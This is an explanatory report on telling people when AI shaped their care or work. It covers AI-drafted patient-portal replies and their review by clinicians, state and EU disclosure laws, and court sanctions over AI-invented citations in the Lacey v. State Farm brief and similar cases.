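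A patient may run out of time to sue before she learns enough to do so. Many states give patients two or three years. Some start counting only when the patient discovers the injury and its likely cause, but they may also set a final deadline that applies even if the cause is still hidden. The EU directive is more generous, because its three-year limit starts only when the injured person knows, or should know, about the harm, the defect and who is responsible for it. The right to sue normally ends ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 if the injury was slow to appear. However, a European court will order disclosure only if the patient first presents a plausible claim, which she can't do if she doesn't know about the program.

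If the woman learns of the vendor's role too late to sue it, she could miss out on part of her damages even if she wins against the hospital. In Stanley's case, the employer had gone bankrupt and was no longer a defendant, but the court said jurors could still consider whether its failure reduced McCarver's share of the blame. In states where each defendant pays only its own share, a hospital may likewise be able to blame a vendor the patient has not sued. If a jury set her damages at $1 million and assigned 30% of the fault to the vendor, the hospital would owe $700,000, and she could not recover the other $300,000 once the deadline for suing the vendor had passed.

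## AI-drafted messages to patients and the duty to disclose

If a patient does not know that software affected her care, the simplest way to help is to tell her. Several US states now require health care providers to do so in some cases, but they disagree about what should happen when a clinician has checked the software's work first. Such checks are usual for replies to patients' messages, which a program often drafts and the doctor then edits and sends.

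### How a program drafts a reply

Many hospitals let patients write to their doctors through a portal, a secure website connected to the record system. Epic, the company behind the sepsis model, announced a pilot of AI-drafted replies in April 2023, and many health systems have since adopted them, according to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence to Improve Kidney Care*. MHAOnline's *Patients Not Told AI Drafted Messages From Their Doctors* reports that more than 150 health systems and medical offices use them, with over a million drafts a month.

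When a patient's message arrives, the record system sends it to a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, along with details such as the patient's name, age and allergies and the notes from the last visit. The model drafts a reply. The clinician can start from the draft or from a blank page, and the reply goes out under the clinician's name. Unless the hospital adds a label, the patient can't tell whether the clinician wrote the reply or only approved it.

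### How often clinicians use the drafts

In the first trials, clinicians did not use most of the drafts. At Stanford, 162 clinicians used an average of 20% of them, according to Physician's Weekly. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the audit logs of 75 professionals at a New York health system from October 2023 to August 2024 and found that they used 19.4%. The system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered. Patients who got an answer got it about 7% sooner. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes another early study, of 10,679 replies, in which doctors with drafts spent longer reading, saved no time replying and sent longer messages.

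These trials used early models, so their figures are now mainly of historical interest, but newer drafts are not always good either. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), clinicians rated draft replies to messages from 51 patients. They preferred drafts from two hospital-managed systems over Epic's, mostly because Epic's were less complete and less empathetic. As drafts improve, clinicians will probably use more of them and edit them less.

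Clinicians can also "use" a draft but keep very little of its text. In a Dutch hospital, clinicians started from the draft in 529 of 919 replies, according to *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*. Only 227 of those 529, about a quarter of all replies, kept more than a tenth of the draft's text. For the other 302, a label saying that AI had written the reply would have been close to false.

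### What doctors leave unchanged

*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots nearly always had to edit an AI draft before sending it. Clinicians made changes far less often in an experiment with simpler questions. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) asked nine eye surgeons in India to answer each of 144 common questions about cataract surgery in three ways: from scratch, by editing an AI draft, and by telling the AI what to change. When the surgeons could edit the drafts directly, they approved 110 of the 144 without changes.

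The clinicians had probably read the drafts they sent unedited, since the study's averages imply that they spent about 21 seconds on each, and the drafts were roughly 60 words long. But they did not always agree with what they approved. One surgeon said he would have told patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, but he left in the draft's advice of one week because it was "not completely wrong". A patient who received that reply would have assumed the advice was her surgeon's own.

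The drafts still seem to have helped on average. Other surgeons, who did not know how each answer had been produced, rated 14 of the answers written from scratch as harmful, compared with seven of those based on editable drafts. However, the questions were general and came without a patient's record, so the experiment could not show whether doctors notice when a draft overlooks something about a particular patient. When the surgeons edited directly, they made 39 deletions and 14 additions. The radiologists in Singapore also removed the program's findings far more often than they added their own.

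Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, studied real messages at Stanford, using a second AI program to look for errors in 1,570 drafts. The 132 drafts that clinicians had used averaged 0.27 errors each, compared with 0.69 for the rejected ones, so clinicians were fairly good at avoiding bad drafts. The faults they avoided were mostly obvious ones, such as the wrong name or an incomplete answer. Subtler omissions, such as failing to direct the patient to more urgent care, were slightly more common in the drafts they used than in those they rejected.

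That last finding is weak. The used drafts contained only 36 errors, so the difference could come down to one or two messages, and the checking program's labels fully matched a doctor's on only half of 100 test messages. The researchers also looked for errors in the drafts rather than in the replies that patients received, and clinicians may have corrected some errors before sending. To find out how many errors clinicians miss, researchers would have to plant errors in drafts and count how many remained in the replies clinicians sent.

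### How patients react to a label

Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, tested how patients respond when told that AI wrote a message. In late 2023 they surveyed 1,455 volunteers, nearly all of them current or former patients of Duke University's health system. The volunteers read imaginary exchanges about a prescription refill, a side effect and a possible cancer on a scan. Doctors had written some of the replies, and GPT-3.5, a model now long out of date, had written the others. Regardless of who or what had written a reply, the researchers labeled it as written by AI, labeled it as written by a person or left it unlabeled, so some labels were false.

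| What the label said | Share satisfied with the exchange |
|---|---|
| AI wrote the reply | 78% |
| A person wrote the reply | 82% |
| No label | 81% |

An AI label lowered satisfaction by 0.09 points on a five-point scale compared with no label. But the volunteers rated the AI's text 0.30 points higher than the doctors', whatever the label said. An AI reply labelled as AI would therefore have scored about 0.2 points higher than an unlabelled reply from a doctor. The label lowered satisfaction no more for the message about a possible cancer than for the one about a refill. The volunteers were older and better educated than the people who did not respond, and real patients with a frightening scan might react more strongly.

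There was no significant difference between an unlabelled reply and one credited to a person. Cavalier and colleagues suggest that people assume a human author unless someone tells them otherwise. If so, a hospital that doesn't disclose its use of AI leaves many patients wrongly believing that a person drafted the reply.

The team also asked which of five labels people preferred. The most popular, which 33% ranked first, credited the message to the doctor "with the support of automated tools". That label would fairly describe a draft that the doctor had largely rewritten, but it would be misleading on the 110 answers that the Indian surgeons approved unchanged. The term "automated tools" could also just as easily mean a spelling checker.

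### Two precedents from teleradiology

CMS faced a similar question about remote doctors when it was preparing its 2011 rule on vetting them by proxy. One commenter wanted hospitals to tell patients about telemedicine and obtain their consent, so that patients could decline it. CMS refused, pointing out that a hospital's medical staff generally decides which procedures need consent, beyond those specified by law. It saw "no difference" between remote and on-site radiologists, so the same consent policy applies to both, provided the remote radiologist works within the privileges the hospital has granted.

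That condition makes the argument reasonable. The patient does not have to judge the remote radiologist because the hospital has already found the radiologist competent and must pass on any complaints. Hospitals have no equivalent duty to vet most AI programs, and many have used predictive models without testing them locally. The argument is much stronger for a program that the hospital has tested and continues to monitor. CMS's reply also dealt only with consent, and a hospital can tell patients about a remote reader or a program without asking their permission.

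The European Society of Radiology took the opposite view three years later. In the *ESR white paper on teleradiology*, the society asked for the radiologist's name on the report and argued that patients could not give informed consent without knowing that a remote service might read their scans. It also wanted patients to learn the radiologist's qualifications before they agreed. The society could not enforce any of this, and its 2016 survey suggests that many patients still did not know about remote reading.

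Giving patients the radiologist's name is more useful than giving them a general notice, because they can then look up the radiologist's licence or complain to the right authority, and their treating doctor can call the radiologist. The equivalent for software would be the program's name and version, which an investigator could use even though few patients could do much with it.

### Laws that require a notice

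California nearly required a label on AI-drafted replies. An early version of its bill AB 3030 covered AI used "to generate responses for health care providers to communicate with patients" (California Legislature, *CA AB3030*). An amendment then exempted written messages that a person had read and reviewed, as the Medical Board of California (2024) noted in its analysis.

Since January 2025, the law has required messages about a patient's health that are written by generative AI to begin with a prominent disclaimer and explain how to reach a person. Neither requirement applies if a "human licensed or certified health care provider" has read and reviewed the message, according to Legalfina's *Section § 1339.75*. Almost every AI-drafted reply that a doctor sends through a portal should be exempt.

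There is a good argument for waiving the disclaimer when a clinician has checked the message. A clinic that wants to avoid the disclaimer must have the message checked, which can remove errors that a disclaimer could only warn about. The disclaimer is also more informative if it appears only on unchecked messages. But the law does not define a review or require any record of it. The lawyer Carolyn Metnick advised clinics to make sure that review does not become a rubber stamp, noting concerns that the exemption could give patients a false sense of security.

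Texas has two relevant laws, and neither exempts doctors from disclosure because they have reviewed the AI's work. *S.B. No. 1188*, in force since September 2025, requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to review the records it creates and to tell their patients that they use it. The law counts recommending a treatment based on the patient's record as diagnostic use, so it would probably cover a drafted reply that suggests a new medicine, but not one that confirms an appointment.

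The second law, the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, took effect in January 2026. It requires a notice whenever a provider uses AI "in relation to health care service or treatment", normally by the day the care begins. But the notice must say that the patient "is interacting with" AI, and patients do not interact with a program that drafts their doctor's reply. Reed Smith called the wording "clunky". The Texas Medical Association's *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws* describes the duty as applying to care in which the patient interacts with AI. The law firm AGG, in *Texas Requires Providers to Make Disclosures to Patients*, thinks it could affect virtually any AI used in care. On the narrower reading, the law would require a notice about chatbots, which patients can often recognise, but not about programs they never see.

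Patients cannot sue under this law. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, and a provider has 60 days to correct a violation before the attorney general can go to court. The notice can also be a link to a web page, so many patients may see it only among the paperwork for their first visit.

Other states have imposed narrower duties. Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) reports that Louisiana and Rhode Island now require providers to tell patients when AI records or documents a visit. Alabama and Minnesota require insurers to tell members that they use AI to review coverage, and Utah will require the same from January 2027. Colorado loosened its requirements in May 2026, when it replaced a broad AI law with one that generally accepts a prominent notice on a public website and exempts most uses by health care providers.

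The European Union's AI Act requires that people be told when certain high-risk AI systems make, or help make, decisions about them. If such a decision significantly harms someone's health, safety or rights, that person can also ask for an explanation of the AI's role. Both provisions apply to a list of uses that includes deciding who qualifies for public benefits and sorting emergency patients by urgency. Drafting a doctor's messages is not on the list. Most radiology software isn't either, because the Act classes it as high-risk under separate rules for medical devices and other regulated products.

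The EU postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products, according to Leaseurope. The right to an explanation depends on the same list of high-risk uses, so even for those uses it will probably have little effect before then. Providers of systems that generate text must already mark their output in a machine-readable form, and Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) gives 2 December 2026 as the deadline for older systems. A patient reading her doctor's reply would not see such a mark, and it might not survive the doctor's edits.

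| Rule | Applies from | Must the patient be told about a draft that a doctor has checked? |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 3030 | January 2025 | No |
| Texas SB 1188 | September 2025 | Probably, if the draft suggests a diagnosis or treatment |
| Texas HB 149 | January 2026 | Only on the broader reading |
| EU duty to inform about high-risk AI | December 2027 | Probably not, since this use is not on the list |

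### Whether telling patients helps

A notice gives patients a choice only if it arrives in time and they have an alternative. Someone who gets an AI-labelled reply about a new symptom can call the clinic, and the contact instructions that California requires make that easier. But the woman with a suspected brain bleed at two in the morning cannot sensibly ask the hospital to turn off its triage program.

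Notices can also help trace errors. If a surgeon tells a patient two weeks in person and she later reads one week in a message labelled as AI-drafted, she has a reason to ask which is right. A general notice at the first visit is much less useful, because it does not identify which message or scan the software affected. A hospital might even use it against her, arguing that she should have suspected the software sooner and that her time to sue had therefore already run out.

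Trust is harder to assess. Telling patients that AI drafted a message slightly lowers their satisfaction at the time, but they may react worse if they find out later, as Randall Rentsch did when he read about Cigna's PxDx system. A patient who discovers that AI drafted some of her doctor's messages may start to doubt the ones the doctor wrote. The Duke survey did not test how patients react when they find out later.

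The main argument against notices is that they may achieve nothing. Cavalier and colleagues cite the bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby, who argues that a bare notice means little to patients, while a full explanation of the technology and its risks may overwhelm them. A notice that AI "may" be involved also becomes less informative as a hospital uses more programs. A label could also make patients ignore good advice. The small fall in satisfaction at Duke suggests that most would not, but the researchers did not ask whether people would follow the advice in the message.

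The case for telling patients about the use of AI is strongest when they receive the program's own words and can easily question them. It is weaker for a program that works in the background, such as a triage tool, where testing and monitoring would protect patients better than a notice. Cavalier and colleagues also consider letting each patient decide whether to be told, which they find ethically reasonable but hard to put into practice. A patient portal might make this easier by storing the choice as a setting.

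### Recording the program in the file

Hospitals need to label AI-drafted messages and keep the original drafts if patients are to ask questions and get reliable answers. Without a label, patients may never know that there is a draft to ask about, and a label alone does not preserve what the AI wrote.

AI drafts are often already recorded. Chen and colleagues obtained 146,681 sets of messages from about three months at Stanford, each containing the patient's question, the AI's draft and the reply that the clinician sent. An investigator with such a set could immediately tell whether the advice to wait one week came from the program or the surgeon. But the draft may be stored where neither the patient nor the next doctor will see it. A line in the patient's file could name the program, its version and the clinician who approved the reply, which would be the nearest equivalent to the named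 radiologist that the European society wanted.

Texas already requires behaviour analysts to personally check any treatment material that AI helped to produce and to document the check in the client's file, according to Manatt Health. California could likewise limit its exemption to messages for which the clinic has kept the draft, the final text, and the times when the clinician opened the draft and sent the message. These records would reveal a doctor who approved each draft in two seconds, but not one who read every draft and left doubtful advice in place.

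## A court brief containing AI research its signers did not know about

AI-written work can be hidden from colleagues too. In April 2025 a Los Angeles lawyer sent another firm an outline without saying that he had researched it partly with AI. The other firm turned the outline into a brief, and five days later a judge was trying to find a court decision it cited that did not exist. The lawyers' sworn statements, attached to the sanctions order in *Lacey v. State Farm* (US District Court for the Central District of California, 2025), show how the error got past each of them.

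### How the outline became a brief

Jacquelyn Lacey was suing her insurer, State Farm, over its handling of a claim. State Farm had withheld some internal documents, arguing that they were confidential legal communications. The court had appointed Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge, as special master to handle part of the case on its behalf. On 7 April he asked both sides for further briefs on whether he should inspect the documents himself.

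Two firms represented Lacey. Trent Copeland, a partner at Ellis George, was busy preparing for a trial, so he emailed his notes and an outline to the lawyers at K&L Gates. He had used Google's Gemini and two AI tools made for lawyers to prepare the outline. A K&L Gates associate wrote the brief. He checked the cases he had found himself but not the ones in the outline, because he had once worked at Ellis George and believed the firm had already checked them. Copeland assumed that whoever drafted the brief would check the citations. A K&L Gates partner presumed that Ellis George would check them before filing.

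K&L Gates blocked its lawyers from using AI tools unless they had been trained on them, but that policy could not prevent another firm from emailing them research done with AI.

### The correction that missed most of the errors

Wilner received the brief at about noon on 14 April. He found its authorities persuasive and looked some of them up in Westlaw, a legal database. A long quotation attributed to a real 1985 decision was not in that decision, and he could not find a case called *Booth v. Allstate*. Just after four o'clock he emailed the lawyers about both.

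By about six they had filed a corrected brief. Copeland supplied the replacements, and the associate told Wilner that the two references had been "inadvertently included". Neither of them mentioned AI, and the associate still did not know it had been used. The corrected brief contained about half a dozen other errors produced by AI.

Wilner was not satisfied, and the next day he ordered the lawyers to explain under oath what had happened and whether they had used AI, and to check every citation. About nine of the 27 were wrong in some way. Some only gave the wrong page, but others contained invented quotations, and one was to a second non-existent case that Wilner had not spotted.

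He concluded that the lawyers' collective conduct was "tantamount to bad faith". He struck out their briefs, refused to order any of the disclosure Lacey wanted, and made the two firms pay State Farm $31,100. Most of that, $26,100, covered the special master's fees for dealing with the problem. He did not penalise any individual lawyer. Lacey did not have to pay, but she lost the dispute over the documents because of research she had no part in.

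Both sides had filed their briefs at the same time, with no right of reply. Lacey's lawyers argued that the errors therefore could not have harmed State Farm. But State Farm also had no reply brief in which to warn Wilner about the false citations. He wrote that he had come close to including them in a judicial order.

### What a lawyer's signature certifies

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who presents a document to a federal court certifies that its legal arguments have a basis in law, a belief the lawyer must have reached "after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". Readers take the lawyer's signature, much like a radiologist's on a final read, to mean that a qualified person has examined what the document is based on. A lawyer may use a colleague's research, just as a radiologist may start from someone else's draft, but cannot delegate the duty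 to check it.

The government accused Reddy and The Radiology Group of fraud over unread scans, and had to show that they acted knowingly. Rule 11 can be easier to break because some courts ask only what a reasonable lawyer would have done, so an honest mistake is no defence. Other courts require bad faith, or something close to contempt of court, when a judge raises the matter without a request from the other side.

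The electronic signature on the brief in *Lacey* was Copeland's, so the case is not quite one of a signer who didn't know. K&L Gates's lawyers were named on the front page. The firm pointed out that it had neither signed nor filed the brief, but Wilner made it share the bill.

A clearer example is *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc.* (2026), a patent case in Kansas. Five lawyers signed two briefs in July 2025, and only one of them knew that ChatGPT had supplied much of the case law. Judge Julie Robinson held that all five had broken Rule 11.

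| Lawyer | What he did before signing | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Co-counsel who used ChatGPT | Did not check its citations | $5,000 |
| Lead lawyer | Did not read either brief | $3,000 |
| Senior lawyer at the lead lawyer's firm | Did not read either brief | $3,000 |
| Local lawyer who filed the briefs | Read both but checked no citations | $1,000 |
| Junior lawyer | Drafted other passages and made small edits | None |

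The local lawyer's fine was lower partly because he accepted that he should have checked. Robinson spared the junior lawyer because his superiors had not expected him to question a colleague with 30 years' experience. She pointed out that the two signers who had read nothing could have left their names off the briefs. Their signatures made the briefs look more thoroughly checked than they were.

The lead lawyer's firm had banned AI altogether. Robinson ordered him to introduce procedures for checking the firm's filings, because a ban without training, enforcement or checks would not stop it happening again, especially when the firm worked with outside co-counsel.

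### Looking up a case and rereading a scan

Checking a brief usually takes little time or money compared with the trouble it prevents. At five minutes each, looking up the 27 citations in *Lacey* would have taken two and a quarter hours. Even at $1,000 an hour, that would have cost $2,250, about a fourteenth of what the firms had to pay.

Anyone with access to a legal database can find out whether a case exists, and two people who look will get the same answer. Checking a scan requires a qualified reader, and two radiologists may still disagree about what it shows. Rereading a scan does not necessarily take longer than looking up a case. Radiologists at Northwestern needed less than three minutes to report an X-ray.

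| Question | How to check | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the case exist? | Search a database | Almost anyone |
| Does the quotation appear in it? | Search the text | Almost anyone |
| Does the case support the argument? | Read the decision | A lawyer |
| Does the scan support the report? | Read the scan again | A radiologist |

The third check is most like an over-read. The Kansas brief cited a real appeals court decision to argue that an expert's opinion can be admissible even if it rests on a partly wrong reading of the patent. In that decision, the court had approved excluding expert evidence because it relied on a wrong reading. A search would have confirmed that the case existed, but only someone who read it would have noticed the problem. In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Brinsa describes a lawyer who learned that quotations in his filing were invented. He removed the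 quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. The court ordered him to pay $2,500.

As AI tools get better at citing real cases, more of the remaining errors will probably be of this kind, and checking them will take more work. Looking up the decisions an AI cited also won't reveal a relevant one that it left out. A radiologist faces the same difficulty with a draft report that fails to mention a bleed.

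Opposing lawyers gain from finding each other's mistakes, a safeguard that radiology lacks. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, they identified fabricated citations within five days. But they may have to pay for that work themselves. Overstock's lawyers compiled a table of the errors in the Kansas brief, but Robinson could not award their fees as a sanction because she had acted on her own initiative. A New York judge, however, ordered an attorney to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered his false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

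Opposing lawyers also miss false citations. In *Tom Withers, III v. City of Aberdeen*, in the US District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi, lawyers on both sides cited a total of six non-existent cases. None of the lawyers knew about any of the false citations until the court raised the matter. The court cancelled the trial date while it dealt with the problem.

### How courts treat the lawyer who was not told

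Many of these cases involve a lawyer from another state, who can appear only alongside a local one. The local lawyer is like a radiologist who signs a report drafted by someone far away. In the Mississippi case, neither local lawyer knew that their colleague had used AI, and neither had reviewed the filings that carried their signatures. The court held that both had broken Rule 11, as had the two who used AI.

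Courts tend to give lighter penalties to lawyers who were not told that a filing contained AI research. In January 2026 a judge in Philadelphia sanctioned two lawyers over a filing with at least eight false citations. The out-of-state lawyer had to pay $4,000 to a legal charity, according to Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026). The local lawyer, who had promised the court under oath that he would be responsible for her filings, only had to send the decision and his firm's AI policy to a local bar association. eDiscovery Today's *Case Citation Hallucinations Lead to Different Sanctions for Each Lawyer* (2026) reports that the judge gave him credit for promptly admitting the error and taking further training. In another case, a Delaware magistrate judge found three lawyers at fault but fined only two. The third, the local lawyer, had received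 the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for it, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

This leniency is fair to people who own up, but a brief that arrives on the day it is due leaves little time to check it. Courts could reasonably expect local lawyers to insist on an earlier deadline or ask for more time.

Some judges also require lawyers to disclose AI use. Law360's *Judges' AI Orders Keep Trickling In as Fake Citations Persist* describes a rule that José Arteaga, a magistrate judge in Pennsylvania, adopted in May 2025. Lawyers must identify the AI-generated parts of a document, name the tools and certify that they have checked every citation. They can meet the first two requirements only if they know that AI was used. The K&L Gates associate swore that he had never knowingly relied on AI, and he could honestly have said the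 same on a disclosure form. He would still have had to certify that he had checked the citations, whether or not AI had written the outline.

Bar associations have mostly focused on checking and supervision. The American Bar Association's 2024 opinion on generative AI, which Robinson quoted, tells managers to set clear policies and make sure their staff are trained. California's guidance tells lawyers to scrutinise AI output carefully, and Texas's tells them always to verify it. The passages she quoted do not cover what a lawyer should tell colleagues at another firm.

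### Whether a label would have prevented the error

Wilner thought Copeland had put the K&L Gates lawyers "in harm's way" by not telling them about the AI, and Copeland agreed he should have told them. A label would probably have helped. The associate was already checking the cases he found himself and worked at a firm that was wary of AI, so he would have had good reason to check the others.

Knowing about the AI use might have helped even more after Wilner's email. The K&L Gates partner thought that the two bad citations were isolated and most likely came from a technical problem with the filing. Someone who knew that AI had helped with the outline would have had reason to suspect the rest of the brief. The lawyers might then have withdrawn the brief that evening instead of submitting the defective correction, which Wilner considered perhaps the worst part of the affair.

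But knowing about the AI did not make Copeland check the citations. He had read the State Bar's guidance on AI's risks, and he still did not check after Wilner failed to find one of the cases. One of the Mississippi lawyers filed more AI-generated documents with false citations in another court two months after her sanctions hearing. In Kansas, two lawyers never opened the draft, so a label on it would not have helped them.

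A vague warning does not seem to work either. According to his firm, Copeland had told his colleagues that his notes were "not intended to be a guide". They could easily have taken this as modesty about his arguments, since it gave them no reason to doubt that the cases were real.

The associate's most important mistake was thinking that someone at Ellis George had already looked up the cases. He could have made the same mistake about an outline written entirely by a person. A useful label would therefore show which citations someone had checked, who had checked them, and which came from AI. Similarly, a junior doctor who passes an AI-drafted report to a senior could note whether they had read the scan before seeing the draft.

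Copeland could not say whether one of the tools had invented the material or he had copied it incorrectly into his notes. If he had saved each tool's answers with the outline, his colleagues could have found out which citations to distrust.
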